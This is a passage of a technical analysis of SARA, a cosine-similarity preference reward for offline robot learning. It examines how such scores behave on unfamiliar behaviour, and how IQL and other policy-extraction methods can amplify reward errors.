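The paper calls the formula a proxy, chosen because the SimCLR loss also compares exponentials of cosines, and leaves a full theoretical treatment to future work. Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so their difference lies between −2 and 2, and the probability between 0.12 and 0.88. The formula therefore cannot give 95% confidence, even in the clearest case. The probability reaches these limits only if the two prototypes point in opposite directions. If they are at right angles, the range narrows to 0.20–0.80.

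The formula also uses a different temperature from training. SimCLR divides every cosine by 0.1 before taking exponentials, whereas the formula leaves the cosines as they are, which amounts to a temperature of 1. A latent with a cosine of 0.9 to the preferred prototype and 0.5 to the other gets a probability of 0.60, but would get 0.98 at the training temperature. To find out which temperature better matches people's preferences, one could group held-out segments by predicted probability and count how many in each group people preferred. Rajaram and colleagues judge their reward by the policies it produces, which doesn't test whether the probabilities are accurate.

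Label errors show how inaccurate the score can be as a probability. In the earlier example with all good segments at $g$ and all bad ones at $-g$, flipped labels don't change the direction of the prototypes. A good segment therefore gets a probability of 0.88 whether 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels are wrong, although the true share of good segments labelled as preferred is 100%, 80% and 60% respectively. This insensitivity protects the reward from bad labels, but it also means the probability doesn't reflect how reliable the labels are.

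The scale of the score matters because a policy maximises a sum over steps. With opposite prototypes, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2\cos(z_t, z^*)})$, so it ranks single steps exactly as the cosine does, but it can rank sequences of steps differently. For example, a steady walker might have a cosine of 0.5 at each of two steps, while an erratic one has 1 and then 0.05. The erratic walker has the higher total cosine (1.05 against 1.00), but the steady one has the higher total probability (1.46 against 1.41).

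Even adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Episodes for the hopper and the walker end when the robot falls, so a robot that earns 0.5 per step gains by staying up. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the same robot lose 0.5 per step, so it can lose less by falling early. Rajaram and colleagues normalise their rewards with functions from Preference Transformer before training a policy, but a uniform rescaling cannot correct uneven gaps between rewards.

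The formula cannot express uncertainty, because the probabilities of its two outcomes, preferred and non-preferred, always sum to 1, with no third outcome for "unlike either". Labellers called 38% of the hopper replay pairs neutral, and these segments are in both of SARA's sets, so a familiar, middling hop should get a probability near 0.5. An unfamiliar movement may well get the same probability, because in 16 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any given prototype averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

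*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) solves a similar problem in classifiers by adding an extra class that outweighs the ordinary ones far from the training data. A third term in SARA's denominator could do the same, but it would have to grow with distance from the data, and cosine similarity does not.

### Leaving out the non-preferred prototype

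The probability depends on both prototypes, but in practice SARA's reward is only $\cos(z_t, z^*)$. If the prototypes are exactly opposite, leaving out the other prototype does not change how latents are ranked.

With prototypes at right angles, the versions can disagree. Let $z^* = (1, 0)$ and $z_n^* = (0, 1)$:

| Latent | Cosine to $z^*$ (SARA's reward) | Cosine to $z_n^*$ | Difference | Probability |
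|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B = (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.80 |

SARA's reward is higher for A, which also resembles the rejected behaviour quite closely, whereas the probability is higher for B. Training doesn't rule out this arrangement, because SARA's loss is already close to zero when the prototypes are at right angles.

The June 2025 version of the SARA paper states that leaving out the second term worked best in all experiments. In the later test of four weightings on the hopper replay data, the choice barely mattered. Nearly opposite prototypes would explain this, but a weaker condition is enough. Suppose the prototypes are at right angles and all the recorded latents lie on the arc between them, at an angle $\theta$ from $z^*$. The reward is $\cos\theta$ without the second term and $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ with it. Both fall as $\theta$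 goes from 0 to 90 degrees, so they rank the recordings identically. The rankings can differ only when they include latents off the arc, such as B. A test on recorded behaviour can therefore show little difference between weightings even if the choice matters a great deal for behaviour outside the recordings.

### Why similarity need not fall with distance

It is natural to expect a similarity score to drop as behaviour gets stranger. Cosine similarity has no such property. Let the prototype be $(1, 0)$ and let the encoder pass on its two inputs unchanged, say forward speed and sideways sway. A walker at $(2, 1)$ scores

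$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}} = 0.894,$$

and one at $(20, 1)$, ten times as fast, scores

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2 + 1^2}} = 0.999.$$

If the recordings contain only speeds around 1 or 2, the second walker is far outside them but still scores higher than the first. More generally, as a latent moves along a straight line $a + t d$, its score approaches $\cos(d, z^*)$, so for large $t$ the score depends on the direction of travel and not on the distance. The latents that score above 0.9 form an infinite cone that reaches 26 degrees to either side of the prototype.

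Real encoders are not the identity, but a large class of networks behaves in the same way. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive one unchanged. A network of such units divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if one keeps scaling up any input $x$, it eventually stays in a single region. From then on the output is

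$$f(\beta x) = \beta V x + a,$$

with a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. For large $\beta$ the direction of this output is that of $Vx$, so (unless $Vx$ is zero) the cosine settles at $\cos(Vx, z^*)$.

A network with two units is enough to show the consequence. Let the input be a speed $x$ and the latent $(\max(0, x),\ \max(0, 1-x))$, with the prototype again at $(1, 0)$:

| Speed | Latent | Score |
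|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 100 | (100, 0) | 1 |

This encoder perfectly separates recordings of slow walkers, with speeds near 0, from recordings of good walkers, with speeds near 1. It also gives a speed of 100 the maximum similarity score, and no label in the dataset contradicts that.

Hein and colleagues studied classifiers that turn unbounded outputs into probabilities. They show that, under a mild condition on the network, the probability of some class approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Adjusting the temperature after training does not reveal such inputs. SARA avoids this extreme confidence because its probability is capped at 0.88 and its reward at 1. But a policy is trained to maximise the reward, and an unfamiliar input can still reach the cap.

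The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range. Joint angles and torques are also bounded, so a robot cannot follow a ray to infinity. But it may not have to go far. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that ReLU networks often start to behave linearly close to the training data.

The theorem doesn't cover the attention and layer normalisation in SARA's standard transformer layers. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the components of a vector to have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned gain and offset. If the vector $\beta V x + a$ enters such a layer, the output for large $\beta$ is close to the output for $Vx$ alone. Layer normalisation thus stops the vectors from growing, but it gives nearly the same output to an input and to one ten times further along the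 ray. As before, the score levels off at a value that depends on the direction. This follows from the architecture, and plotting SARA's score along such paths would be an easy way to check it.

### Distance and density

A reward based on distance behaves differently. With CLUE's formula and its constant $c$ set to 1, the latent $(2, 1)$ would earn $e^{-2} = 0.14$ for its distance from $(1, 0)$, and $(20, 1)$ would earn practically nothing. The difference disappears if one first scales the latents to length 1. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, spells out that for such vectors

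$$1 - \cos(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - b \rVert^2,$$

so cosine and Euclidean distance always rank them alike. The protection comes from keeping the lengths, and SARA's loss places no constraint on those.

Hein and colleagues prove that one older type of network, the radial basis function network, does give every class about the same probability far from its training data. It adds up bumps centred on the training examples, each of which fades as the input gets further away. Distance between latents is a weaker safeguard than distance between inputs because the encoder can discard information. If it ignores the tilt of the torso, a walker tipping over backwards gets the same latent as an upright one, and the distance between the two latents is zero.

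Another option is to estimate density, or how common a kind of behaviour is in the dataset, but it matters how the estimate is used. Suppose preferred latents form a bell-shaped cloud around $(1, 0)$ and non-preferred ones an equally large cloud around $(-1, 0)$, both with a standard deviation of 1. At $(20, 1)$ the density of the preferred cloud is $e^{-181}$ of its peak, and that of the other cloud is $e^{-221}$ of its peak. Both densities are almost zero, which shows that the point is far from the data. A formula that divides the preferred density by the sum of the two loses this information. Because the preferred density is $e^{40}$ times the other, the formula gives the point a probability of almost 1 of being preferred.

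A density estimate can supplement the reward, for instance as the basis of a penalty, but it can't replace the reward. A dataset from an agent that was still learning contains many falls, so falls can have high density too. Density estimates also aren't always reliable. Hein and colleagues cite findings that generative models sometimes assign high densities to inputs quite unlike their training data.

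### Whether training determines the cosine at all

Cosines can be meaningless even within the data if the training objective doesn't involve them. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for linear models used in recommender systems, which predict how much a user likes an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. For example, two items at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first component of every item and dividing the first component of every user by three leaves all the predictions unchanged, but raises the cosine between these items to 0.8. Doing this to the second component instead lowers it to −0.8.

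One of the two training objectives that Steck and colleagues examined permits any such rescaling, so the data do not determine the similarities. In an extreme case, every item has zero similarity to every other. The second objective does determine the cosines, but it is unclear whether their values are the most useful ones. Deep networks lack such simple solutions, but Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems there because different layers often receive different regularisation. They suggest training on cosines directly as one remedy.

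SARA does train on cosines. Bouhsine argues in reply to Steck and colleagues that this removes the ambiguity caused by rescaling, and names SimCLR as an example. The proof overlooks some special cases. For example, multiplying the first components of $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ by 1.22 and the second components by 0.71 leaves both vectors at length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Such a rescaling is practically impossible with hundreds of varied latents, and an uneven rescaling would normally change SARA's loss anyway. The strongest version of the objection, that the cosines are accidents of scaling, therefore does not apply to SARA.

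Even when the training objective constrains a cosine, the constraint can be loose or the cosine wrong. SARA's loss is nearly as low with prototypes at right angles as with opposite ones, and it involves only labelled segments. Evidence from language also suggests that the same cosine can mean different things in different regions. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared cosines between word vectors from the language model BERT with human judgements in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. The cosines understated the similarity of frequent words, even after controlling for words with several meanings. A common gait and a rare one might likewise need different cosines to count as equally good, though nobody has looked for this in SARA.

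*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for text encoders. The check is related to how unevenly the vectors spread across directions, so it would need adapting to SARA, whose training deliberately pushes the latents into two groups.

### Unfamiliar inputs inside SARA itself

Some of SARA's inputs differ from its training inputs even when the robot does nothing new. The second transformer is trained on subsets of dozens or hundreds of segments, but it encodes a single trajectory to compute a reward. Rajaram and colleagues note that the encoder accepts sets of any size, and use this to explain how the whole preferred set becomes $z^*$. They do not discuss sets of one, so what follows is inference.

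If segments are independent, the average of $n$ of them varies $\sqrt{n}$ times less than a single segment. With subsets of 250, a single segment typically lies about 16 times further from its class average than a training subset does. The second transformer is therefore trained only on points close to each class average, but is then applied to points much further away. This seems to do limited harm on recorded behaviour, since most of the labelled hopper segments in the published map fall into the expected groups.

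The encoder is trained on whole segments but used to score prefixes. Training on shorter pieces made little difference, though it did not cover the first nine steps of an episode. Rajaram and colleagues also tried causal masking, which prevents the encoding of a step from depending on later steps. Without a mask, the encoding of step 5 can depend on step 80 during training, but not when a five-step prefix is scored. Masking removes this mismatch, yet policies did no better with it and sometimes slightly worse, so the mismatch was probably not a serious problem on these datasets.

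Episodes for the hopper and walker can run to 1,000 steps, and the paper's description of the reward includes no limit on the history's length. If the program feeds in the whole history, long prefixes will give the encoder position codes beyond 100, which it was not trained on.

Averaging over time also makes the score slow to react. Suppose a good step is encoded as $(1, 0)$, a bad one as $(0, 1)$, and the prototype is $(1, 0)$. After 100 good steps and 10 bad ones, the average points along $(100, 10)$ and the score is still 0.995. The score falls to 0.71 only after 100 bad steps. Attention might make the real encoder respond faster, but in this simplified version the reward for a step mostly reflects what the robot did earlier.

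### Hopper preferences applied to a walker

The best evidence that SARA's score can remain meaningful when the input changes comes from the transfer experiment in the June 2025 paper, which also appears in the supplement to the revised version. Rajaram and colleagues trained an encoder on hopper data with duplicated leg measurements, then used it to reward real walker recordings.

In this training set, the left leg always moves exactly like the right one. That makes the walker recordings unfamiliar in a precise sense. Suppose a unit in the first layer combines a left-leg measurement $l$ and its right-leg counterpart $r$ as

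$$w_l\, l + w_r\, r = \frac{w_l + w_r}{2}(l + r) + \frac{w_l - w_r}{2}(l - r).$$

As long as $l = r$ during training, both weights receive identical updates, so the difference $w_l - w_r$ keeps its random starting value. When a real walker's legs alternate, $l - r$ is no longer zero, and the latent depends partly on $w_l - w_r$.

The rewards were still useful. Over eight random seeds, the resulting policy scored only a few points below the policy based on the walker's own labels, which scored about 78. Its returns also varied less than those of a policy trained on the environment reward. A similarity reward can evidently work even when parts of the encoder are untrained.

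The shift was favourable to transfer, though. The torso's height, tilt and velocities have the same meaning and the same input positions for both robots, and labellers judge both mainly by whether they move forward without falling. An encoder that relied on the torso and largely ignored the legs would therefore transfer well. The result supports using the score to rank ordinary walking attempts when the reasons for preferring them stay the same. It doesn't test the scale of the score, and the recordings did not include movements that a policy had chosen for their high estimated value.

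### Networks that fall back on a constant

Other evidence suggests that networks extrapolate less wildly than the ReLU theorem implies. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, sketches and noisy photographs. The predictions moved towards a constant, often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data.

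They trace this to the size of the vectors inside the network. Unfamiliar inputs match the learned weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases (constants that each layer adds) dominate the output. The pattern was similar with and without layer normalisation.

This can make a system cautious automatically. In one experiment, a program earned 1 for classifying a picture correctly, lost 4 for a mistake, and earned 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess earns −3.5 on average. As the pictures got noisier, the predictions of a network trained to predict these rewards reverted to the average rewards, so the program abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, which never learned to abstain, kept guessing.

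SARA's loss gives no reason to expect its reward to become cautious in this way. If the encoder produced the same latent for every subset, all the cosines would be 1 and the loss for each latent would be $\log 3$, whichever latent it produced. No constant is better than another, so the one to which the encoder reverts could score anything from −1 to 1 against the prototype. Bradley-Terry rewards share this weakness, because every constant reward predicts an even split. A network trained to classify single segments as preferred or not would instead revert to a probability near 0.5.

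Shrinking a latent also does not change its cosine similarity. Without biases, a latent that shrinks from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.02, 0.01)$ keeps its score of 0.894. The drop in length might have served as a warning, but the cosine does not depend on length.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues report exceptions that matter for rewards. Digits that an algorithm had altered to fool a classifier produced larger internal vectors than normal digits, and predictions further from the constant. The same happened when a network estimated age from photographs of faces with speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because the speckles resembled wrinkles. Searching for behaviour with a high reward is more like altering digits to fool a classifier than like adding random blur.

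### Similarity between images and instructions

Robotics researchers also use the cosine between a camera image and a written instruction as a reward. The encoders in vision-language models map images and text into a shared space, so this reward requires no preference labels. The instruction's vector serves as the prototype.

Such rewards follow a task well in favourable conditions. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) plots the cosine similarity over video clips that each show two actions, one after the other. For the instruction to open a cupboard, the score starts low, peaks when the cupboard is fully open, and falls when the next action begins, so it depends on more than whether a cupboard is in the picture. But the demonstration uses three selected clips of successful actions, and it doesn't test whether a policy could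 raise the score without completing the action. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compares several training objectives for these models using the same architecture and data, but leaves analysis of their failures to future work.

Similarity also depends on which encoder measures it. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) gives an example of two pictures whose captions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the pictures themselves have a cosine similarity of −0.06. A robot could therefore be in a scene that fits almost the same description as the goal, even though an image encoder gives the two a similarity near zero.

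Models that output a score as text instead of computing a cosine also make mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have placed it, and 2 out of 5 to one that had successfully opened a drawer. Because the failed attempt scored higher than the successful one, rescaling the scores would not fix these errors.

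*VLAW* (2026) shows a simple correction that helps when a model is merely too optimistic. Its reward model judges from 16 video frames whether a robot succeeded, and its yes-or-no answers counted too many failures as successes. The researchers instead counted a trajectory as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced these errors on 40 hand-labelled trajectories. SARA's users could choose a cut-off for the cosine in the same way, using a few dozen new labels, and it would be valid for behaviour similar to what they had labelled.

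## How offline policy learning reaches poorly covered regions

When a similarity score is wrong about unfamiliar behaviour, the error does harm only once policy learning acts on it. SARA has two gaps in coverage where this can happen. The labelling gap is between the few segments that people judged and the full dataset, all of which SARA scores. The deployment gap is between that dataset and what the robot does under the learned policy. More labels would narrow the labelling gap, but they can't cover states that are missing from the dataset.

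### How much of the dataset people judged

People judged at most 20,000 steps of the walker's medium-expert dataset, which is part of D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) lists D4RL's "medium" walker dataset as having one million steps. If the medium-expert dataset, which also contains expert recordings, is at least as large, SARA scores at least 50 steps for every step that a person judged.

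The ratio alone need not be a problem. According to Rajaram and colleagues, the people who built the preference datasets sampled the segments from the full recordings, so common ways of walking should appear among them, but rare ones may not. Suppose one segment in 1,000 shows a particular kind of stumble. A million steps make up 10,000 segments, so about ten of them show it, but a random sample of 200 segments would miss it 82% of the time. Even the 1,000 labelled segments of the replay datasets would miss it 37% of the time. SARA still scores a stumble that the labelled segments lack, and that score depends entirely on how the encoder generalises.

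### Learning values from the scores

IQL learns from the relabelled recordings without using the encoder, so it never computes how similar unrecorded behaviour is to the preferred latent. The two-unit encoder described earlier gave a walker at speed 100 the highest possible score, but that score would affect IQL only if a recording contained such a speed.

Errors on recorded behaviour do have an effect, because they spread through the learned values. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Ordinary Q-learning trains this function towards

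$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum ranges over all actions, including ones that nobody recorded in that state, whose values the network can only guess. If one guess is far too high, the maximum selects it and the error becomes part of the training target.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the maximum by learning a second function, $V(s)$, from recorded actions only. It minimises the average of an expectile loss,

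$$L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\, u^2 & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

and $Q(s,a)$ then learns to predict $r + \gamma V(s')$. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher $\tau$ penalises $V$ more for lying below an action's value than for lying above it, so $V$ moves towards the better actions. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that it approaches the value of the best recorded action as $\tau$ approaches 1.

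The hopper and walker experiments use $\tau = 0.7$. If two equally common actions have values of 0 and 1, $V$ is then 0.7, but if the action with value 1 appears in only one recording out of 100, $V$ is 0.02. A rare action that the similarity score overrates therefore hardly raises the estimated value of its state. At $\tau = 0.9$, the setting for the maze tasks, the same action would raise it to 0.08.

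### How a few transitions can dominate the policy

Policy extraction is the step that turns these values into a rule for choosing actions. IQL uses advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions by maximising the average of

$$e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of the action. With $\beta = 0$, this is plain imitation, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates it on actions that seem better than usual.

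The exponential makes this step sensitive to errors. Suppose all recorded transitions (single steps together with the state that follows) really have an advantage of 0, but a wrong reward inflates the advantage of 1% of them by 1. With $\beta = 3$, each of these gets a weight of $e^3 \approx 20$ instead of 1, so their share of the total weight is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 20.1}{0.01 \times 20.1 + 0.99} \approx 17\%.$$

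Kostrikov and colleagues recommend different values of $\beta$ for different tasks. SARA's developers follow the published settings and also cap each weight at 100.

| Tasks | $\beta$ | Weight of an inflated transition | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen arm, robot hand | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Hopper, walker | 3 | 20 | 17% |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 10 | 100 | 50% |

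Without the cap, the share in the maze would be 99.6%. The SARA experiments did not include the maze tasks, so the middle row is the worst case among them.

An inflation of 1 is plausible. If the cosine is 0.1 too high for ten consecutive steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the future reward is 0.96 too high before normalisation. Normalisation matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. In the hopper and walker example, doubling the rewards would raise the share from 17% to 50%, while halving them would reduce it to 4%. Kostrikov and colleagues divide these tasks' rewards by the difference in return between the best and worst trajectories. If SARA normalises the same way and an encoder gives all trajectories nearly equal returns, normalisation will magnify the small differences between them, along with any errors in those differences.

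Uneven weights also leave the policy with less data to learn from. The effective size of a weighted sample is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with $\beta = 3$, this is 28% of the original number of transitions. Park and colleagues observed severe overfitting with this kind of extraction at a temperature setting of 3, on a maze dataset of 100,000 transitions.

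The advantage compares actions within a state, so overrating a posture can give extra weight to the actions that lead into it. If the cosine overrates a crouch, for example, actions that take the robot from a normal stance into the crouch gain an advantage, because the alternatives don't lead to the inflated reward. Once the robot is crouching, every action that keeps it there has a higher value, and $V$ rises too, so none of these actions gains an advantage over the others.

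SARA's use of history creates a further distortion because the reward depends on the whole trajectory so far, while $Q$ and $V$ depend only on the present state and action. Suppose two recordings pass through almost the same posture, one after smooth walking and the other after stumbling. If the encoder averages over time, the smooth recording gets the higher reward at this step whatever the robot does, so IQL can overvalue an ordinary action that followed good walking. This is an inference from the design, and the size of the distortion is unknown. Preference Transformer's reward also depends on history, so it should have the same problem.

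### The highest of many noisy scores

Random error is enough to make an action overrated when there are many candidates, even without a spurious feature or a badly placed prototype. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and each estimated value has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the mean by about 2.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the action with the highest estimate seems about 0.25 better than the average action.

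This selection effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates to 3.2 for 1,000. Differences in the size of the errors matter more. If 90 of the 100 actions are familiar, with an error standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest-scoring action is an unfamiliar one about nine times out of ten. A search for the highest score therefore favours poorly covered behaviour even if the scores there are too low as often as they are too high.

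IQL softens the effect by weighting actions by their advantage instead of picking a single winner. If the errors in the advantage are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, weighting by $e^{\beta \times \text{advantage}}$ shifts the average error from 0 to $\beta\sigma^2$ (ignoring the cap). With $\beta = 3$, this is 0.03 for the familiar actions and 0.27 for the unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.25 and 0.75 when picking the best of 100. IQL still favours behaviour whose score is least reliable, because tripling $\sigma$ multiplies the shift by nine.

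These figures assume independent errors. A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar inputs, so 100 recordings of almost the same stride are closer to one candidate than to 100.

### Copying recorded actions

IQL does not evaluate unrecorded actions in either its value learning or its policy extraction, so an overrated action can gain weight only if it occurs in the dataset. This qualifies the common view that offline learning pushes a policy out of the data. IQL instead pushes the policy towards rare recorded transitions, where the labelling gap is also widest.

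A policy trained by weighted imitation can produce actions that nobody recorded. Park and colleagues point out that its actions stay within the convex hull of the recorded ones, which means that each is a weighted average of recorded actions. The hull can contain bad actions. In the earlier example, averaging left and right steers the robot straight into the obstacle.

One measurement suggests that weighted imitation can take a policy surprisingly far from typical behaviour. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained three policies from the same starting point. They marked out a region meant to contain 95% of the actions of a policy trained by plain imitation, and counted how often each policy's actions fell outside it. The share was 6.8% for plain imitation, 16.8% for a method that maximises the learned value while staying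 near the data, and 31.3% for advantage-weighted imitation. The actions outside the region tended to have higher estimated advantages or values, so the policies had moved towards actions that their value functions scored more highly.

Lin and colleagues interpret this as drift away from the data. The weighted method may instead still be imitating actions in the dataset, since raising the share of a rare recorded action from 1% to 17% also moves the policy out of the region of typical actions. In this test, the weighted method also learned its policy and values jointly, so each could influence the other. IQL's policy doesn't influence its values, which removes one source of drift.

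### Climbing the learned value

Other extraction methods adjust the policy's action directly to raise its estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Park and colleagues call their version DDPG+BC. It maximises

$$Q(s, \mu(s)) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action and $a$ the recorded one. Suppose the recorded torques in some state lie between −0.4 and 0.4 and average 0, and the learned value rises by 1 for each unit of torque. For a bell-shaped policy with a standard deviation of 1, the best average action is $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$ this is 0.2, inside the recorded range. With $\alpha = 1.25$ it is 0.8, twice the largest torque in the data. Weighted imitation could never exceed 0.4, however large its $\beta$.

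When a method trains the policy and the values together, unrecorded actions also enter the value estimates. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) explains that the target for $Q$ in these methods uses the next action the current policy would take, even if no recording contains it.

An overrated action can then raise the estimated values of the states before it, and the policy moves further towards it.

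Climbing the value generally pays off when the reward is right. Park and colleagues compared extraction methods in 16 settings (eight environments with two ways of learning values), using varying amounts of data and 15,488 training runs. DDPG+BC matched or beat advantage-weighted imitation in 15 of them. With values from IQL, the averages were:

| Environment | Advantage-weighted imitation | DDPG+BC |
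|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium data | 53 | 52 |
| Walker, medium data | 73 | 81 |
| Kitchen arm | 80 | 86 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 |

The differences are small on the kinds of tasks that SARA's developers used, but large when the data came from an agent that explored without a task. Park and colleagues advise against weighted imitation in general.

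Newer methods have extended the lead over IQL. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maximises the learned value with a penalty on several candidate actions per state. The penalty pulls each candidate towards the recorded action and pushes the candidates apart, most strongly away from those with low values. The method averaged 90 on the six D4RL maze datasets, against 57 for IQL, and beat IQL in all ten categories of a newer benchmark, OGBench. IQL's scores came from earlier papers.

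Some methods lie between copying and climbing. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using an auxiliary policy to improve actions within a neighbourhood of the data, then training by weighted imitation of the improved actions. Climbing can be impractical for large robot models, and *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) names weighted imitation as one alternative.

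All these results come from tasks with a known reward. They show that policies perform better when they follow the learned value more closely, which helps only to the extent that the value is accurate. Replacing IQL's extraction step with a stronger one could improve SARA's returns where its scores are accurate and make its mistakes more harmful elsewhere.

### Choosing among imitated actions

Lin and colleagues propose training the policy by plain imitation and improving on it only at run time, when they sample several actions from the policy and take the one with the highest learned value. With values learned by IQL, this raised the average success rate from 47.9% to 68.5% on 30 tasks in which a robot has to reach a given goal.

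The value function never changes the policy, so the two can't drive each other away from the data. But the selection effect remains, because the robot executes whichever suggestion has the highest estimate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that more suggestions mean more exposure to ranking errors. With SARA's rewards, the number of suggestions would control how hard the robot searches for a high predicted similarity, and users could lower that number without retraining anything.

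### What conservative penalties can correct

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated values of actions outside the dataset, which makes a policy less likely to choose them. The strength of this penalty is hard to set. On a two-cube task, Lin and colleagues found that the policy left the region of typical actions least often at a strength of 2, but succeeded most often at 10. Above 10, success declined and the policy stayed no closer to the data. They suspect that a very strong penalty flattens the values of good and bad actions alike.

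Finding the best strength required measuring success, which someone with only preference labels can't do without running the robot and judging the results.

A conservative penalty also addresses only one of the two gaps. It can discourage an unrecorded torque, but if SARA's score overrates a recorded stumble, the penalty doesn't apply because the stumble is in the dataset. Penalties for departing from recorded behaviour have the same limitation and may even help preserve the stumble.

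### A preferred latent that matches no recording

OPPO does not maximise a value function, but the fitted latent $z^*$ that its policy receives as input can still take the policy outside the recorded examples.

The triplet loss does little to keep $z^*$ near the data. In one dimension, if the winners' latents are at 1, the losers' are at 0 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is zero at $z^* = 1$, where the distances to the winners and losers are 0 and 1. It is also zero at $z^* = 100$, where they are 99 and 100. Kang and colleagues penalise the length of the encoder's latents, but as they describe it, the penalty does not apply to $z^*$. Once the triplet loss reaches zero, however, it stops moving $z^*$, and their map of the hopper's latents shows $z^*$ close to the latent of an expert trajectory.

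The fitted vector's lead over the best recording's latent varies widely across the nine datasets. On HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, the fitted vector scored 90 and the best recording's latent scored 48, but with medium data the scores were 43.4 and 42.5. Each result averages only three runs, and the standard deviation for the best recording's latent was often around 25 points.

The comparison doesn't establish Kang and colleagues' conclusion that $z^*$ generally leads to better trajectories than any in the dataset. It measures what the policy does when given a recording's latent, and the policy may reproduce the recording badly. On the walker's medium data, the policy scored 65 when given the latent of the best recording and 73 when given the latent of the worst, which would be unlikely if it reproduced both faithfully. Part of the advantage of $z^*$ may be that the policy responds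 to it more reliably.

The results do show that a latent outside the recorded set can work well, but they came from experiments with plentiful labels. Kang and colleagues report the same hopper scores under 50,000 scripted labels, and with 500 such labels the score on the replay data fell from 89 to 69. (It was 93 with human labels, so the number of labels isn't the only factor.) SARA's $z^*$ plays a different role, since no policy receives it as an input. Even if it matches no recording, IQL can only favour the recorded behaviour closest to it in angle.

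### Scoring new behaviour

Two kinds of training would remove this protection because they need rewards for behaviour outside the dataset. In model-based training, a network learns to predict how the robot's state changes, and the policy practises on predicted trajectories, which SARA's encoder would have to score. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) concludes that when the data cover too few states, the policy exploits the network's prediction errors during training and then enters unfamiliar states when it runs. With a similarity reward, the policy could also exploit the encoder's errors.

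In online training, the robot collects new experience. SARA's experiment with the reaching arm trained online, so it tested the score directly on new behaviour, though the task reward also guided the arm.

New experience usually corrects overestimated values, because the estimate falls when the policy tries an overrated action and gets a low reward. Kostrikov and colleagues trained IQL for another million steps online with the environment's own reward, and its total score on six maze tasks rose from 370 to 474. If the reward is instead SARA's similarity score and the encoder overrates a movement, trying the movement only confirms its high value. The error is then in the reward itself, and correcting it takes new labels.

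| Training method | Uses estimated values of unrecorded actions | Computes similarity for new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | No | No |
| Maximising value near the data | Yes | No |
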